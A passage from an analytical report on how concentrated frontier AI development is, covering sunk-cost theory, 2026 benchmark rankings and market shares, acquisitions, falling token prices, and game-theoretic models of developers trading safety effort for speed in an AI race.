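where S is the customers' total spending and F is the sunk cost of entry. If customers spend $100 billion and entry costs $4 billion, there is room for five firms, each of which earns exactly $4 billion above its running costs. If spending rises to $400 billion, there is room for ten. The number doubles, even though the market has quadrupled, because more competitors also means lower prices.

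Tough price competition reduces the number of developers further. If two identical firms undercut each other until the price just covers running costs, neither recovers any of its sunk costs, so only one can afford to enter. This complicates the argument that copying opens up the market. An open-weight model makes entry cheaper for a firm that wants to run or modify it, but it may also leave less money for the next frontier model.

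Endogenous sunk costs differ because firms spend more as the market grows. Suppose a better product would attract an extra 1 per cent of customers' spending. That is worth $1 billion in a $100 billion market and $4 billion in a $400 billion one, so a firm in the larger market can justify spending four times as much on research to get it. Its rivals reason the same way, and a newcomer has to match them. If F in the formula also quadruples, from $4 billion to $16 billion, the number of firms stays at five and the additional revenue funds more research by each of them.

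Sutton's theory sets a lower bound on concentration, so it does not predict an exact number of firms. However large the market becomes, the biggest firms keep at least a certain share of it. Their share may be larger for other reasons, and many small firms may survive by selling cheaper or more specialised products.

Frontier AI looks much more like the endogenous case. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, and many companies could raise that sum. But a model as good as the original GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model. The cost of competing at the frontier depends mostly on what other developers decide to spend, and it has risen because they keep spending more.

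Evidence from other industries gives the theory reasonable support. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared markets with exogenous and endogenous sunk costs and confirmed most of Sutton's predictions. Minimum concentration was lower in markets with exogenous sunk costs, and it fell faster as those markets grew. They also found that in relatively large markets, escalating spending on advertising and research blocked entry altogether. In store-level data on supermarkets, concentration stays well above zero however large the market is. Biotechnology is closer to AI because it depends on research, and Sheldon concludes in *The Biotechnology Sector* that endogenous sunk costs put a bound on market structure there.

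There is also evidence that sunk costs can leave a market with more firms. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products. After allowing for market size and the cost of entry, it found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to running costs. This is probably because sunk costs discourage exit as well as entry. A firm that can't recover the cost of its plant will keep running it as long as the price covers fuel, materials and wages.

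An AI developer that has paid for a model or signed a long lease on chips is in much the same position as the owner of a chemical plant. It can fall behind its rivals and keep selling what it already has. But a chemical plant can make the same product for decades, whereas a developer that wants to keep up has to pay for a new model every time the frontier moves. Barriers to exit could therefore leave many firms selling AI but only a few at the frontier.

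Sutton's later work explains why research spending concentrates some industries more than others. *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of that work, describes alpha as the extent to which a firm can benefit from its research spending. Alpha is high when one firm can take customers from many rivals by outspending them, and low when customers' needs differ so much that a breakthrough for one group is useless to the others. A general-purpose model suggests a high alpha, since the same improvement can attract programmers, lawyers and travel agents. Fast copying would lower it. The reviewer admired the book but noted that Sutton had trouble matching neat theories to messy evidence. Nobody can yet observe alpha directly for frontier AI.

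### User data, talent and AI that helps build AI

Besides the cost of research, Korinek and Vipra point to other advantages of size. They cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s as a precedent. A pioneer attracted many rivals, the competitors lost money for years, and eventually one or a few platforms survived and earned monopoly profits. Economists call this market tipping. Many rivals entered because they hoped to be the survivor, so a crowded market doesn't prove that tipping won't happen.

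Economies of scale and scope are as strong for frontier models as they were for platforms, but network effects are much weaker. The effect of user data is less clear. More users generate more data, which can improve the model and attract still more users, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. If the first million examples improve a model far more than the next million, a small developer can catch up without matching the leader's total.

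User inertia also protects a firm that already has customers. People get used to one product, and a flat monthly subscription makes them reluctant to pay for another. Korinek and Vipra think inertia makes it vastly harder to attract users away from the leader, whereas Arbel and Tokson point to how readily users switch models. Both could be right about different customers, since a business that sends its requests through software can change supplier more easily than a person who has used the same chatbot for two years.

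Training data is becoming harder for newcomers to collect. A survey that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the software OpenAI uses to gather text. Google and Meta have their own supply from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. A newcomer can use synthetic data instead, but then needs more money for chips.

Researchers also tend to go where the compute is, because they want to train the best models and work with others who know how. A newcomer usually has to hire experienced researchers from the market leaders, at a premium. The supply grows slowly because the skills take years to acquire and universities are losing many of the people who would teach them. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, a shortage of talent would give the newcomer a higher unit cost or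 a lower ceiling, the sort of disadvantage that kept team 2 out.

Self-improvement, which underlies the winner-takes-all view of AGI, could be the most important advantage, and it is one that the platforms did not have. Korinek and Vipra call it an intelligence feedback loop and think it already contributes to the pace of AI progress. Google, for example, said in 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code.

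Suppose one developer's model makes its researchers 20 per cent faster and a rival's model makes the rival's researchers 10 per cent faster. If the problems stay equally hard, the leader gains about 9 per cent on the rival in each round. Diminishing returns and the spread of knowledge, which Arbel and Tokson emphasise, could cancel that gain. The gain also depends on the leader keeping its best model to itself, because competitors can use the model for their own research if the leader sells it to everyone.

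Suppliers could also reduce the number of developers. A company that sells chips or cloud services and also develops models can refuse to supply a rival or charge it more. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models. Combining the two businesses can lower prices, since the customer no longer pays one profit margin on the chips and another on the model, but an independent developer may not survive long if its suppliers would prefer to take its place.

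Korinek and Vipra cannot derive a definite number of firms from this, and their forecast has become more tentative. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a 2023 version of their study, they saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. In November 2024 they found fierce competition and described tipping as a risk. Developers still had high fixed costs and low running costs, so economies of scale were evidently a poor guide to how many rivals would appear in the short term.

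### What happens when the market grows?

It is hard to tell these theories apart by counting developers at one moment, because several of them are compatible with three or four firms. Their predictions differ more clearly as the market grows, so the table shows what each theory implies if the market, or the prize, becomes four times larger.

| Account | Effect on the number of frontier developers |
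|---|---|
| Contest in which teams maximise their chance of winning | Stays at one |
| Exogenous sunk costs | Doubles, in the textbook case |
| Endogenous sunk costs | Changes little, because spending rises with the market |
| Korinek and Vipra | Rises if the market grows faster than the cost of a frontier model, and falls if it grows more slowly |

In the contest, a prize of 4 raises the two teams' coefficients to 38 and 30. Team 1 invests nearly five times as much as before, and team 2 still stays out. Growth would allow more developers to enter only if it changed their objective or gave them another source of income.

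Korinek and Vipra said in 2024 that the number of firms a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast", but that they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. At Anthropic, revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fourfold. If the whole market had grown like that, it could support more developers than a year earlier. But Anthropic may have won some of that revenue from competitors, and much of the $900.9 billion it has committed to spend does not yet appear in its accounts. Sutton's theory would also predict commitments on that scale, because a developer whose market has grown fourteenfold has far more reason to outspend its rivals.

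## Is frontier development in fact concentrated?

The theories allow for anything from one frontier developer to a growing number, so answering the question requires a count. The count depends on how far a developer can trail the leader and still qualify. One reasonable rule is that a developer is at the frontier if its best model at least matches the world's best model from six months earlier, and near the frontier if it at least matches the best from a year earlier.

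The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, has the figures needed to apply this rule up to mid-June 2026. The top score was 161.3 then, up from 154.7 six months earlier and about 147 a year earlier.

| Developer | Country | Best score by mid-June 2026 | Weights of that model published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 161.3 | No |
| Anthropic | United States | 161.0 | No |
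| Google | United States | 155.1 | No |
| Meta | United States | 154.6 | No |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 | No |
| Z.ai | China | 152.7 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | 151.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 148.9 | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at the frontier, and Meta missed the cut by less than 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. At least nine developers were near the frontier, five American and four Chinese. The Chinese total may be too low, because Baidu, Xiaomi and Tencent also had models in the top 30 for web coding on Arena in November, according to ITHome's weekly summary, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena is a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* describes the French developer Mistral as the only European firm anywhere near the frontier.

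Rankings from late 2026 support a similar count. On 27 October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's best model 58 points on its index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Google then released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In Arena's overall ranking by user preference for the last week of November, Google's models took the top three places, followed by one from Meta and six from Anthropic. OpenAI had no model in that top ten but had four in the top ten for web coding.

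Four developers are at the frontier in late 2026, all American, though Meta's place rests mainly on users' votes. At least five more are close behind. Rankings can make the gap look larger than it seems to users. The best Chinese model ranked 22nd on Arena's overall list, but ITHome gives its score as 1488, against the leader's 1527. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

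All nine are companies, not government laboratories. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba develop AI within much larger businesses, while the other five specialise in it. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so these two specialists aren't fully independent. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) draws on a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, to argue that such deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. Google's minority stake does not give it control of Anthropic, but Google profits when Anthropic succeeds, so it has less reason to compete hard against it.

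### Customers and suppliers

A few developers also have most of the users. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the monthly users of AI assistants, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent, according to Tech Digest, which cites the research firm Sensor Tower. Every other assistant had less than 5 per cent. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) presents the same figures as a sign of growing competition, because ChatGPT's share had never before been below half.

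Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With shares of 46.4%, 27.7% and 10.3%, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alone contribute about 3,030.

The index has fallen fast, though. The Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊 (2026), in *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？*, gives shares of visits to chatbot websites, a different measure from monthly users. In the year to May 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 76.4 to 52.7 per cent, while Gemini's rose from 8.9 to 27.3 per cent and Claude's from 1.6 to 8.9 per cent. The three chatbots' combined contribution to the index therefore dropped from about 5,900 to 3,600. However, ChatGPT lost share mostly to Gemini and Claude, which are also made by frontier developers,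 and the three together still had 89 per cent of visits.

Revenue is harder to divide because Google and Meta don't sell AI as a separate business. If China's six leading developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the two American firms earn about 91 per cent of the eight companies' combined AI revenue. Chinese developers are therefore much further behind in revenue than in capability.

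Concentration is greater among suppliers. In 2023, the three largest cloud providers held 74 per cent of the world market for cloud services of every kind, and Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief. More recent evidence also suggests high concentration. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from a European think tank, found that Nvidia's dominance had grown despite competition from Google's TPUs, although the market for models had become more competitive than its researchers expected.

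Microsoft, Google and Amazon can make money whichever developer leads, because they collect cloud fees whether a business runs Claude, an older version of ChatGPT or an open-weight model from China (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026). Microsoft and Meta both used Claude heavily inside their own businesses, but over the past year both have replaced some of that use with their own models to save money.

### Buying up the competition

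Large companies have also absorbed smaller AI firms, often without formally buying them. In a typical deal, the larger company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leaders. The start-up still exists on paper, which can help the larger company avoid review by competition authorities. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists several examples: Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection in 2024, Google's deals with Character.AI for $2.7 billion and the coding firm Windsurf for $2.4 billion, and Nvidia's agreement in December 2025 to pay the chip designer Groq $20 billion. Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, whose team Amazon hired, had all trained their own models, so these deals removed potential frontier developers as well as makers of applications.

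Two purchases in 2026 extended the pattern to businesses that many developers depend on. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and had promised to keep it open. SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool that let its users choose between models from several developers. OpenAI responded in August by announcing plans to end Cursor's access to its models. Neither purchase reduced the number of frontier developers, but Nvidia gained influence over how open-weight models reach their users, and SpaceX gained an existing group of customers for Grok.

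Consolidation could speed up if investment in AI collapsed. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion on chips, research and staff, then runs out of money when investors lose confidence. A company with cash could buy the business for $4 billion, a fifth of what the developer spent, and there would be one fewer competitor.

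Earlier booms left behind infrastructure that helped newcomers. After the dot-com crash, for example, later internet companies could use fibre-optic cables laid by bankrupt firms. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust probably would not spread the benefits as widely, because the conditions that allowed this in the past are missing. It suggests that open-weight models could serve a similar purpose to the cables, since anyone can keep using them after their developer fails. AI chips would be less useful to newcomers than the cables were, because chips become obsolete within a few years.

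Wheeler's argument depends on the dominant firms still having cash when the others run out. They have large businesses outside AI, but they are also exposed to a crash in AI. Sharma reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a crash would turn gains like that into losses. Investors once expected these firms' profits to prevent a railway-style boom and bust, as Fortune (2026) reports, but those profits no longer cover the investment at four of the five biggest spenders. Wheeler's prediction is plausible because a bust would probably still hurt specialist developers more than Google or Microsoft, but a severe bust could leave the likely buyers short of money too.

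### How secure is the lead?

Concentration does not seem to protect the leaders, because the best model rarely keeps its position for long. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

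The leading model can change without the leading developer changing. In Epoch AI's table, six models set a new high between August 2025 and March 2026, and five of them came from OpenAI. The other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for about three weeks. The rapid turnover is good evidence that developers have to keep improving, but much weaker evidence that new developers can reach the top.

Open-weight models provide a better test because any company can build on them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.4 five months after Gemini 3 Pro did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5, but more than eight months later. These scores suggest that the best open-weight models were roughly five to nine months behind the leading models in the first half of 2026. The lag is uncertain because each score has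 a margin of error of several points. The leading models have recently gained about 16 points a year, so a three-point error would change the estimated lag by about two months.

The gap may have grown since. Artificial Analysis reported in October that the best open-weight model had gone from 3 points behind the leader to 12. It had also just changed its index so that 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on, so the new tests could explain some of the widening. The 12-point figure also slightly understates the gap, because the model it counts as the best open-weight one was Moonshot's, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

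Chinese developers have kept up with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which had almost the same score. Five months after SpaceXAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of it using less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the difference to disappear. Part of the difference comes from better engineering under American export controls, and part from the advantages of following other developers, which may include distillation.

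DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors in American technology companies in January 2025, partly because people believed that it had cost less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. If V3's final run used about a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, all of that compute would have cost nearer $56 million, which would still have been cheap.

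### Falling prices

Buyers have benefited from this competition. Developers charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The OECD calculates that the quality-adjusted price per token of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Over the same period, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47.

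The OECD also counts the developers with models on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning models that no other model beats at their price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays on this frontier for only a few months. A cheap model can be on it while being much less capable than the best models, so the eight are not necessarily frontier developers in the sense used in the table above. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

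Individual releases show how quickly one developer can undercut another. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all matched or beaten the $0.32 per task that Z.ai had offered a week earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the index but cost $1.04 per task rather than $2.75. At the end of July, a DeepSeek model scored 50 on the index for about $0.03 per task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Customers who want the last few points on the index therefore pay at least 13 times as much per task, and many evidently still do.

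More businesses may be settling for less capable models. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens used, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. The companies expected the share to reach 41 per cent within a year. These figures measure use, not spending. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as the others, a third of the tokens would account for only about 5 per cent of spending. Cheaper tokens also don't always mean smaller bills, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots do.

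### Catching up gets cheaper while leading gets dearer

The evidence for concentration is mostly about the cost of building a leading model, and the evidence against it is mostly about the cost of matching an existing one. Suppose that building a leading model costs $1 billion this year and that this cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as the cost of the largest training runs did until 2024. Suppose also that the cost of matching any given model falls to a seventh of its previous level each year, a cautious estimate based on comparing DeepSeek V4-Pro with GPT-5.

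| Year | Cost of leading | Cost of matching last year's leader | Cost of matching the year 1 leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | – | – |
| 2 | $2.4 billion | $143 million | $143 million |
| 3 | $5.8 billion | $343 million | $20 million |
| 4 | $13.8 billion | $823 million | $3 million |

Anyone with $20 million can match the first year's best model by year 3, so the number of developers with that capability grows quickly and its price falls. Meanwhile, fewer companies can afford to lead. The middle column shows the cost of staying one year behind, which is the relevant cost for a developer like Moonshot or Z.ai. This is much cheaper than leading, but the cost also rises by a factor of 2.4 a year. If these trends continued, the number of developers near the frontier would eventually fall too, unless their revenue grew as fast or they let the gap widen.

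Whether the leaders can keep paying depends on how much customers value a lead of a few months. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur also expect competition to push prices towards marginal cost, so they think developers will look for profits in products built on top of the models, such as software that becomes part of a company's daily work and is hard to replace. Such products could lock customers in even if the models remained interchangeable. Anthropic's recent growth may already be partly due to them.

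### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: how much capital it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become.

| Scenario | Capital needed | Are models interchangeable? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Yes | Makers of applications and firms that distribute them |
| Brent Crude AI | High | Yes | Owners of infrastructure |
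| Specialized Frontiers | Low | No | Firms with their own data and a strong position in an industry |
| Big AI | High | No | Frontier developers |

A market for generic AI would resemble the market for medicines whose patents have expired. The clearest sign of it would be that a newcomer with modest funding matched the leaders within weeks, and prices then fell to roughly the cost of running the models.

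In Brent Crude AI, developers' tokens are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to develop frontier models. There would still be few frontier developers, but customers would switch between them over small price differences, and margins would shrink.

Specialized Frontiers would have different leaders in different fields. Arena is slight evidence of this, with Google ahead overall and Anthropic in web coding. But both are general-purpose developers with very large budgets. Stronger evidence would be a much smaller firm beating them for years in a field such as law or engineering because it had data they couldn't get.

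The Big AI scenario requires each new generation of models to cost more and to stay ahead long enough to repay the investment. Open-weight models lagging further behind the frontier and persistently high margins at the leading developers would both suggest this scenario. Gahntz argues that only this scenario would justify frontier developers' valuations. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios.

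OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments put the market on the high-capital side for now, which leaves Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Falling prices, frequent changes of lead and the growing use of open-weight models favour Brent Crude AI. Anthropic's 85 per cent margin after the cost of serving customers favours Big AI, as does the wider open-weight gap in October, unless the new tests caused it. The margin is probably the best single indicator to watch, because it would be among the first figures to fall if customers stopped paying extra for the most capable model.

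## Does having fewer rivals make the race safer?

Whether fewer frontier developers would make people safer is hard to test because there is only one AI race to observe, so most answers come from mathematical models. Most of these models imply that extra rivals make the race more dangerous. But their assumptions differ, and in one model the race is most dangerous with exactly two developers.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

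In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 lowers its score by 0.7, and if it wins, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

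The parameter μ determines how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping all its safety effort, but when μ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap. The model also includes enmity, e, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

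The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same effort. Cutting s slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance at

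s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is enmity, again up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer that to losing.

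The table applies these rules at an enmity of 1 to show the chance of a disaster.

| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities usually raises the danger because some races turn out to be close. When μ is 10, two teams that know nothing choose full safety, since a small cut would rarely change who wins. If they know they are nearly level, the leader has to give up almost all its safety effort to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker. That is unlikely with five teams, which is why five are safer than two in one part of the table. However, when both μ and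 enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Today's developers know a good deal about one another. Public benchmarks rank their models, and the lead changes often. This resembles the most dangerous row of the table, where leads are small and everyone can see them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were closer to the first row, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers may still not know how hard AGI will be to build, but they have a much better idea of what next year's models will take.

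### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety lowers a team's score. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have each firm divide scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI leads to "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe. Their model holds the industry's total resources fixed, regardless of the number of firms. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom.

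Suppose the industry has 100 units of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. If two firms hold 50 units each and each puts 20 into speed, the total for speed is 40, and the winner has put 30 into safety. If five firms hold 20 units each and each puts 12 into speed, the total rises to 60, and the winner has put only 8 into safety.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms still race but expect AGI to make them worse off rather than better off. For example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that reaches it first, a catastrophe would cost every firm 10, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × 10/2 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5. With three, each expects about −0.7, so all three would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that left the race would still face an expected loss of 3 from a catastrophe its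 rivals might cause, and would lose its chance of the prize, so it stays. The critical size in this example is between two and three firms. The example keeps the chance of a catastrophe fixed, but in the full model extra firms also raise it.

Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which suggests that it helps explain why some AI leaders warn about their technology while investing billions in it. A leader's belief that their own firm would be more careful than the others could also explain this behaviour. *The Suicide Region* (2025) supports the general point with a different model, in which developers stop racing only if they themselves bear the harm from ruin. Otherwise, the risk of losing the race outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn more.

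Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but it makes AGI more dangerous above that size. One explanation is that below the critical size, a firm expects to gain from being in the race. Extra resources bring that gain closer and so make it worth more, which gives the firm more reason to protect it by spending on safety. Above the critical size, extra resources bring an expected loss closer, and the firm's only hope of getting something in return is to win. A limit on compute could therefore backfire if there are few firms, because it might take away resources they would have spent on safety.

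### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race quantitatively over a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's compute doubles every six months. Each developer puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

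The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. Delay reduces the hazard by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with models that are already dangerous. When developers put half their compute into capability research, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points through the extra research time and raises it by 2.6 through the longer exposure. The net reduction, 8.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is the value of a month, V.

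V shrinks as developers slow down. They stop slowing down when it has fallen to

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay has to meet. N is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of its value that success loses with each month of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the prize of commercial leadership. Gan sets it at 0.075, so arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5. The prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of the period is π, here one half. The other half is value that every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. With three developers, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month.

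The first term, Nr, contains the hazard externality. Suppose there are three developers and V is 0.6 per cent. A developer that delayed alone for a month would reduce only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total, so the cumulative hazard would fall by 0.2 percentage points. All three would become about 0.2 per cent more likely to survive, a combined gain of 0.6 per cent of one developer's stake. But the developer that delayed would gain only 0.2 per cent and lose 0.25 per cent through the delay, so it doesn't wait. The hazard externality is the 0.4 per cent that would go to its rivals. Under a common rule all three would wait, and each would gain 0.6 per cent for the same loss of 0.25 per cent.

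The second term comes from the prize. If one of three developers delays by a month, its rivals become more likely to win, so it loses a further 2.5 per cent of its stake. Adding r, which is 0.25 per cent, brings its total loss to 2.75 per cent. Its own delay gives it only a third of V, so V has to reach 8.25 per cent before waiting is worthwhile. A common rule delays everyone equally and leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so V has to reach only 0.25 per cent.

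| Regime | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three developers is an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that offered them "for the sake of example". Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their compute into capability research, the share the model assumes for an 18-month takeoff. The other rows show what the model implies if that scenario is right.

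The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent only if developers almost stop capability research and wait nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best result would be a 30-month takeoff and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is still a large reduction from 75 per cent, and it is probably closer to what a government could achieve.

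### How much of this depends on the 75 per cent?

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe in the three-developer race. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original calculation. If the chance in the race is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes three developers choose a 50 per cent research share. The danger is so small that discounting and the hazard externality lead them to exceed that share even without a prize.

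Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, below that limit. These estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model should be higher, but it could still be much closer to 25 per cent than to 75.

The main cause of the race also depends on the level of danger. In the 75 per cent case, removing the prize contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if developers first start counting all the danger from their own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The order matters because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize. Averaged over both orders,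 the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the improvement in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case. Gan's evidence that the contest is the main cause therefore holds only if the danger is high.

### Does a new rival add danger of its own?

For the main results, Gan assumes that an extra developer doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed, so when a fourth joins, each developer's share falls from a third to a quarter. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it leaves out the added risk that something could go wrong at the fourth developer.

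If each developer instead adds its own hazard, the effect on speed can reverse. The hurdle rises from 7.5 per cent a month with two developers to 8.3 with three, then falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each developer races slightly less hard once there are more than three. The industry's total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, because there are more sources of danger.

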